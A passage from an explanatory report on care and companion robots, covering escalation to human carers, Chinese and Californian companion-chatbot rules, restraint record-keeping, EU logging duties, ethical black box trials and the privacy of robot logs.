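| Talk of suicide or self-harm | Nearest carer, to sit with the person, and the on-call clinician | Emergency services |
| An allegation of abuse | The person responsible for safeguarding, away from the ward or classroom | A deputy, then the outside authority |

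If an allegation comes with immediate danger or severe distress, the robot should call a carer other than the one accused to comfort the person, without repeating the allegation. At the same time, it should send the person's exact words only to the safeguarding lead. If it can't tell whom the person is accusing, it should call the nurse in charge instead of choosing a carer at random.

The robot should not investigate, because a leading question such as "Did he hit you?" can influence a child's account and weaken it as evidence later. It also must not promise to keep a secret. It only needs to give a short prepared reply that tells the child they did well to speak up and which adult will hear about it. A person then has to judge what was meant, because a program can easily mistake "I'm dying of boredom" for a crisis, or miss an old man's remark that he won't need his winter coat.

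Bringing in a human can go wrong. Commenting on draft Chinese rules for emotional chatbots, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that the problem could get worse if another person suddenly appears in a conversation the user believed was private. This objection is strongest for an app, where the newcomer is a stranger. In a care home, the robot can say that Maria from the night staff is on her way, and the resident probably knows her.

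### Duties under Chinese and Californian law

China's final rules came into force on 15 July 2026 without the passage Daum objected to, which would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. Article 13 of the final text, translated in full by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), instead sets two levels of response. If a provider finds that a user's emotions are swinging to extremes, it must promptly produce content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help. If the user clearly shows a threat to life or health, such as self-harm or attempted suicide, the provider must intervene, for example by offering help, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

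The first level makes the stay-and-soothe answer a legal requirement. The second requires a call to a human, who may not be able to come. For example, a care-home resident's emergency contact may be a son in another city, while the night nurse is 20 metres away. The rule could also harm a child if the provider contacts a guardian whose abuse caused the crisis. Article 19 adds a kind of stop rule. When a user asks to leave, by voice or otherwise, the provider must end the service promptly and may not keep the conversation going. A provider could comply with both articles by ending the conversation and still making the call.

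The rules don't mention robots, so it is unclear whether they cover them. They apply to services offered to the public that imitate a person's character and way of communicating in order to provide sustained emotional interaction, including by sound and video. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, says that companion services of this kind are in use in childcare and elderly care. A talking companion robot fits the description fairly well, but a transfer robot that only says "lifting now" falls outside the rules. The draft, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), covered "products or services" with emotional interaction, while the final version is narrower and covers only services, and only if the interaction is sustained. A manufacturer that sells robots to hospitals could also argue that it isn't serving the public. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*,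 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise companies on the rules, treat them as one part of a wider system that includes separate 2026 standards for the physical safety of humanoid robots. On that view, a companion robot's conversation could fall under one set of rules and its body under another.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a procedure for handling talk of suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses such thoughts, the procedure must include a message referring them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, but the operator doesn't have to contact anyone. An adult living alone with a phone may find the message useful, but a resident with advanced dementia, or a seven-year-old on a ward, is unlikely to call a hotline.

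This law doesn't mention robots either, but some probably fall under it. It covers AI systems that converse in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, whether or not they have a body. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists stand-alone devices such as voice assistants among the exclusions. But the California Legislature's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* limits that exclusion to a speaker with a voice interface that doesn't sustain a relationship and is unlikely to provoke an emotional response. A robot that remembers a resident's grandchildren and asks after them probably wouldn't qualify for the exclusion. The law wouldn't cover Paro, because it doesn't talk. A robot like Robin is harder to classify, since a human operator controls it much of the time.

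Suppose a resident tells such a robot at three in the morning that she wants to die. Under the Chinese rules, the provider would have to contact her son, while under the Californian law the robot would have to refer her to a hotline. Neither requires anyone to tell the night nurse, so the home itself has to put the nurse's number into the robot.

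## What must be recorded and who may see it

Once a carer has taken over and the person has settled, someone has to record what happened. Care law requires detailed records when staff restrain or seclude a person, and European product law will require many robots to keep logs. A facility could comply with both and still have no useful record of a robot that frightened a child, because the care-law requirement applies to staff actions and the robot's log may be on the manufacturer's server.

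### Records that staff must keep

In American psychiatric residential units, the Code of Federal Regulations gives staff until the end of the shift in which a restraint or seclusion finishes to document it in the resident's record. The entry must include:

- the order, with the practitioner's name, the date and time, and how long they authorised the measure
- when the measure actually began and ended
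- the emergency that made it necessary
- the time and results of the one-hour assessment
- the names of the staff involved

If the resident is a minor, the facility must tell the parents as soon as possible after the measure begins, and record when it told them and who did so. It must also report any death, serious injury or suicide attempt, whether or not staff restrained anyone. The report is due by the end of the next business day and goes to the state Medicaid agency and normally to the state's protection and advocacy body, which defends the rights of disabled people.

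The facility must hold two debriefings within 24 hours after a restraint or seclusion. In one, the resident and the staff involved discuss face to face what led to it and how to avoid another. The facility can leave out a staff member whose presence might harm the resident, and can invite the parents. In the other, the staff involved meet their supervisors and managers to review what set off the emergency, what else might have worked, what they will change and whether anyone was hurt. The resident's record must show who attended each meeting, who was excused, and any change to the treatment plan.

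English schools have had similar duties since April 2026. The Department for Education tells them to record the names of the pupil and staff directly involved, the pupil's relevant needs, and the time, date, place and approximate length of the intervention. They should also record why staff judged the intervention necessary, any injuries, and any support given afterwards. The staff involved should write the record as soon as they practically can, aiming for the same day.

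For a significant use of force, the record should also describe what led up to the incident, any known triggers, any attempts to de-escalate, and the type and degree of force. The minimum record for seclusion, or for restraint without force, leaves these out. If a robot's noise upset a pupil and a teacher then shut the pupil in a side room without using force, the school could fill in every required field without mentioning the robot.

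Schools must also inform the parents of pupils under 20 in writing, again aiming for the same day, even if the parents agreed to the measure in advance. If telling a parent would probably lead to serious harm to the pupil, staff must tell another parent or, if there is no safe one, the local authority.

### Logs that European law requires of machines

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify situations in which the system might be dangerous and monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to keep the logs that it controls, and Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, such as a hospital or care home.

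The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive, adds two kinds of log. One covers the decisions of safety software in machines with "self-evolving" behaviour (broadly, machine learning). The other covers interventions in the machine and the versions of safety software installed after its sale. "Intervention" here appears to mean altering the machine, whereas in the care rules it means restraining a person.

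| Duty | Minimum time kept | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: automatic event logs | Six months, unless other law such as data protection law provides otherwise | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Machinery Regulation: safety decisions | One year after collection | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation: interventions and software versions | Five years after the software is installed | 20 January 2027 |

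The AI Act dates are those set by the July 2026 postponement. The six-month period comes from the Act as adopted in 2024, and the Machinery Regulation's periods come from its 2023 text.

The AI Act's logging rules don't cover companion robots that aren't high-risk, and the duty to keep records of safety decisions for one year probably doesn't cover robots that stop according to a fixed rule. The Machinery Regulation also requires its logs "exclusively" so that the manufacturer can show a national authority that the machine complies. A daughter who wants to know why a robot held her mother in the air for a minute would therefore have to rely on other law.

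### What falls between the two

Suppose a robot stops in the only doorway of a common room and a child spends ten minutes trying to get out. No staff member is present, and the robot rolls away before anyone returns.

The American rules require staff to document an intervention, but no staff member intervened or knows that anything happened. In an English school, the separate duty to record seclusion might apply, but staff must state on the form who was directly involved and why the measure was assessed as necessary, and nobody could do either. The robot's log may well include its wheel positions throughout those ten minutes, but neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation requires anyone to copy that data into the child's record or tell the parents. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but a frightening ten minutes without an injury would probably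 not count.

A failure to stop is even harder to find. Suppose a resident weeps quietly during a transfer and the robot carries on. Staff don't believe they restrained anyone, so they write nothing. If the robot logs only its alarms, it will have no record of the incident either. Article 12 arguably requires more, since the logs are meant to expose risks such as missed distress, but it doesn't list what a care robot must record.

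A facility therefore has to set its own rule for when to make a record. It could require one whenever a robot stops for distress, calls a carer, touches or blocks somebody who is upset, or fails to do something that a carer, a relative or the person concerned thinks it should have done.

### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017 Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Marina Jirotka of Oxford proposed fitting robots with an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record and timestamp what the robot sensed, its key decisions and its internal state. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* argues that the law should require such a recorder in every robot, because without one it is "more or less impossible" to find out what a robot was doing before an accident.

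*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard that anyone may use, for investigating near misses as well as accidents. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) suggests that the same data could help designers find faults and let a robot answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" The draft specifies only what data to record and in what format. It does not specify who may read the data, which is at least as hard to decide in a care home.

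The researchers tested the recorder by staging accidents with volunteers and asking investigators who did not know the script to work out what had happened. In the April 2022 pilot, a neighbour found an older man injured on his kitchen floor beside an overturned chair. His assisted-living robot, a Pepper, was wandering aimlessly. It was supposed to call for help if he stopped moving, but apparently had not. Two investigators examined the robot, the room and the log, and interviewed the man, the neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the manager of the housing.

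Winfield reports that the investigators correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident, although some of the testimony was unreliable. He withheld the details because the team wanted to repeat the exercise. According to RoboTIPS, the research project that staged the accidents, the investigators in the full version that July also reached the right conclusion. The project promised a full report, but no title in its list of *publications and useful links* is clearly that report.

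The published accounts therefore don't show which facts came from the log, which came from witnesses, and which the investigators could not establish. No second team worked without the log, so the exercise cannot show how much difference the log made. A fictional account of the same inquiry, written before anyone staged it, suggests how log and witness evidence might fit together. In that story, the log contains no fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the sensors in the flat and asked aloud for help with the connection. The investigators learn only from the cleaner that she wiped the robot with disinfectant every week, which had probably damaged its own sensors.

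### Where a log runs out

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives a much fuller account of a later staged accident. A volunteer playing a warehouse worker wore a powered suit for the arms, so the lessons for care robots are indirect. The recorder stored 12 values every second, six on the wearer's muscle signals and the suit's responses to them, and six on the position, torque and temperature of the elbows. Because of a fault on the day, it captured nothing from the muscle sensors.

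In the script, the worker quarrelled with a colleague, who fell and hurt his back. Later the worker was lifting boxes alone when one fell on his face. He said the suit had stopped responding.

The investigators could not determine whether he had pushed his colleague. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms during the quarrel, which suggested that he had not, but they had little confidence in this without the muscle data. The log also covered only the elbows, so a shove with the shoulder might have left little trace. They were much more confident that the suit had lost all power in the accident with the box, because every value had dropped to zero at that time.

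They were right, because the team had deliberately cut the power. But Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "unambiguous" evidence, then acknowledge two pages later that a row of zeros could equally mean the recorder had failed. They recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. A care robot needs this even more, because its failures to act matter so much. If the log for an afternoon in the lounge is blank, the manager has to know whether the robot detected nothing, was charging in a cupboard, or had stopped recording.

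The investigators also struggled to read the data and asked for graphs or a way to play the events back. A parent or a night manager would find it even harder. The investigators later thought they should have studied the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions, but they warned that a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened. A facility could reasonably let the investigator read the log first, but ask the staff and the person for their own accounts before showing it to them, because a care worker who has already seen "stopped at 08:14:09" may sincerely remember it that way.

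The project's June 2023 staging concerned psychological harm. In the scenario, a young girl had become so attached to a robot dog that it caused her stress, partly because a software virus had changed its behaviour. The team staged only the inquiry, for ethical and practical reasons, and the investigators used the log and witnesses to find the cause of the misbehaviour. The girl's distress was scripted, so the exercise did not test whether a log could reveal it.

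### A sample log for the nine-year-old

The fictional record below follows the first case from when the child starts crying through to the debriefings. It assumes an American residential unit and a robot that calls two carers at once and makes one brief attempt to soothe the child. In this version, the child later runs toward the road and a care worker restrains them.

| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
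|---|---|---|
| 19:42:10 | Robot | Possible sobbing, distress score 0.24. Threshold for stopping is 0.30. No action. |
| 19:42:22 | Robot | Child covers both ears. No rule uses this sign. No action. |
| 19:42:40 | Robot | Crying, score 0.71. Child walking towards the door. Stop rule triggered. |
| 19:42:41 | Robot | Starts to clear the doorway. Calls care worker A (next door) and care worker B (upstairs). |
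| 19:42:44 | Robot | Stationary 1.5 metres from the door. Doorway clear. No contact with the child. |
| 19:42:52 | Robot | A accepts the call. Robot tells the child that A is coming and starts a familiar story. |
| 19:43:01 | Robot | Crying louder, score 0.85. Story stopped. |
| 19:43:04 | Robot | B accepts the call. |
| 19:43:20 | Robot | A confirms at the robot that she has arrived. A human is now in charge. |
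| 19:44 | A | Child runs out of the building towards the road. A holds the child. B is with the child next door. |
| 19:46 | A | Hold ends. A and the child walk back. |
| 19:47 | Nurse | Takes a verbal order from the child's treatment team physician. |
| 19:50 | Physician | Assesses the child face to face. No injuries. |
| 20:05 | Nurse | Tells the child's mother by telephone. |
| 20:10 | Shift leader | Saves the robot's log and attaches it to the incident record. |
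| 21:40 | A | Completes the written record. Shift ends at 22:00. |
| Next day, 10:00 | A | Debriefing with the child, who says they had been looking for A. |
| Next day, 11:30 | Manager | Staff debriefing. The robot will no longer park near the door, and covering the ears becomes a stop sign for this child. |

If the robot had recorded only its alarms, the log would start at 19:42:40 and A would seem to have arrived within 40 seconds of the first sign. Because the log also includes the two signs the robot ignored, the unit can see that the child had been showing distress for at least 70 seconds when A arrived. The unit also now knows that its threshold was too high for this child and that its rules left out an important sign, so it can act to reduce the extra 30 seconds.

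The robot can list an ignored sign only if its sensors detected it. If a child sat rigid for five minutes before the first sob, the log might not show it, and only someone in the room could have added it. No sensor reading could have revealed that the child was looking for A. That emerged in the debriefing, which the law requires because A restrained the child. If the child had calmed down at the door, no rule would have required anyone to ask.

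The robot's clock must also match the staff's clock. If it ran two minutes slow, the log would record A's arrival at 19:41:20, and an inspector comparing the log with the staff's entries would think she had been in charge for almost three minutes before the child ran out.

Limited storage is not a good reason to record less. Twelve values a second, as in the exoskeleton, add up to about a million a day, or roughly four megabytes at four bytes each. A month of data would fit easily on a cheap memory card.

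### The objection that this is surveillance

A robot can easily record everything, which also makes its log worrying. A care-home robot works where residents live, so its log might show when a resident cries at night, whom she pushes away, and how long she spends in the bathroom. She may never have agreed to this recording, or may be unable to understand it. Nurses also write notes about residents, but they leave out most of the day.

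Other people could use the record against the resident. A care home manager who sees 40 distress events in a month might look for their cause, but might also raise her fees, ask a doctor to sedate her, or tell her family that the home can no longer care for her. If 36 of those events were false alarms, the log would make her look distressed far more often than she was.

These are good reasons to limit the log, but a log is still needed, because residents who cannot describe what a robot did to them have the most to lose if nobody else can describe it. Designers usually propose storing events instead of video, deleting the records soon, and restricting who can read them. All three measures help, but each also has a disadvantage for the person it is meant to protect.

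The log that Meng and colleagues describe for their robot dog records evidence, scores, commands, mode changes, deadlines and alerts, but no video or sound. It also records the score behind each deadline and any alert that failed to send. A reviewer could use it to check whether the robot followed its rules, but not whether its scores reflected the person's actual distress. A score of 0.24 might come from a sob, a cough or the television, and if the detector cannot recognise quiet weeping, the log will show low scores for a resident who wept all afternoon.

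As a compromise, the robot can hold the last two minutes of sound, continually overwriting them, and save them only if it stops, it calls someone, or a person presses a button. This protects the privacy of ordinary conversation, but if the robot misses someone's distress, the recording is lost unless somebody notices and presses the button within two minutes.

The loss matters less for a transfer robot, because readings from its joints and force sensors describe what it does quite well. They can show that the resident pushed at 08:14:07 and that the arm stopped two seconds later, without anyone filming her half-dressed.

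Deleting logs after a week would limit what a curious employee or a hacker could find, but families often learn late that something went wrong. If a son visits every 30 days and the home keeps the log for seven, the records of about 77 per cent of incidents will be gone before his next visit. Legal claims can come even later, since a person injured as a child in England can usually bring one until they turn 21. For a high-risk robot, a week would also fall short of the AI Act's usual six-month minimum.

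It makes more sense to delete the most intimate material first. A home might start with periods like these, which go beyond the legal minimum in places, and check them against local law:

| Record | Kept for | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound saved around a stop or call | Two weeks, or until any inquiry ends | The person or their representative, and the investigator |
| Second-by-second scores and sensor readings | Six months | The investigator and inspectors, and the person or their representative on request |
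| Event log | One year | The person or their representative, the staff caring for them, and inspectors |
| Incident report | As long as the rest of the care record | The same people as for the care record |

The person the log describes has the strongest claim to see it. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, people can ask for a copy of their personal data and should normally get it within a month. A record of screams in a single bedroom is personal data even if it contains no name. Residents of American nursing homes can see their personal and medical records within 24 hours of asking, not counting weekends and holidays, though it is unclear whether that includes a file on a robot maker's server. If a resident cannot understand a table of scores, someone has to explain it aloud or with pictures.

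Relatives have a weaker claim to see the record. The parents of a young child will normally see it unless that would put the child in danger, an exception like the one in the English schools guidance. An adult resident may not want her daughter to read what she told a robot, and her age doesn't give her daughter a right to read it. If the resident cannot decide for herself, whoever may lawfully act for her should see what they need to protect her, usually the incident report and the events around it but not months of conversation.

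Staff starting the morning shift need to know about any stop the night before, but they don't need access to a year of records of a resident's distress. The log also records how quickly staff respond. If managers use it mainly to discipline slow responders, staff may start to accept calls before they can attend to them, or leave the robot in its cupboard. A home could promise not to punish anyone based on the log alone, while still using it to investigate neglect or abuse. The log should also record who opens it, since the people who could most easily misuse it already have access.

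Inspectors and investigators need the original file, but a home may not have it if the robot sends everything to the manufacturer, because the AI Act requires each party to keep only the logs under its own control. Before buying the robot, the home should insist on being able to save a complete copy itself on the day of an incident. Otherwise, after an injury, it would have to ask the manufacturer for the evidence, even though the manufacturer's robot may have caused the injury.
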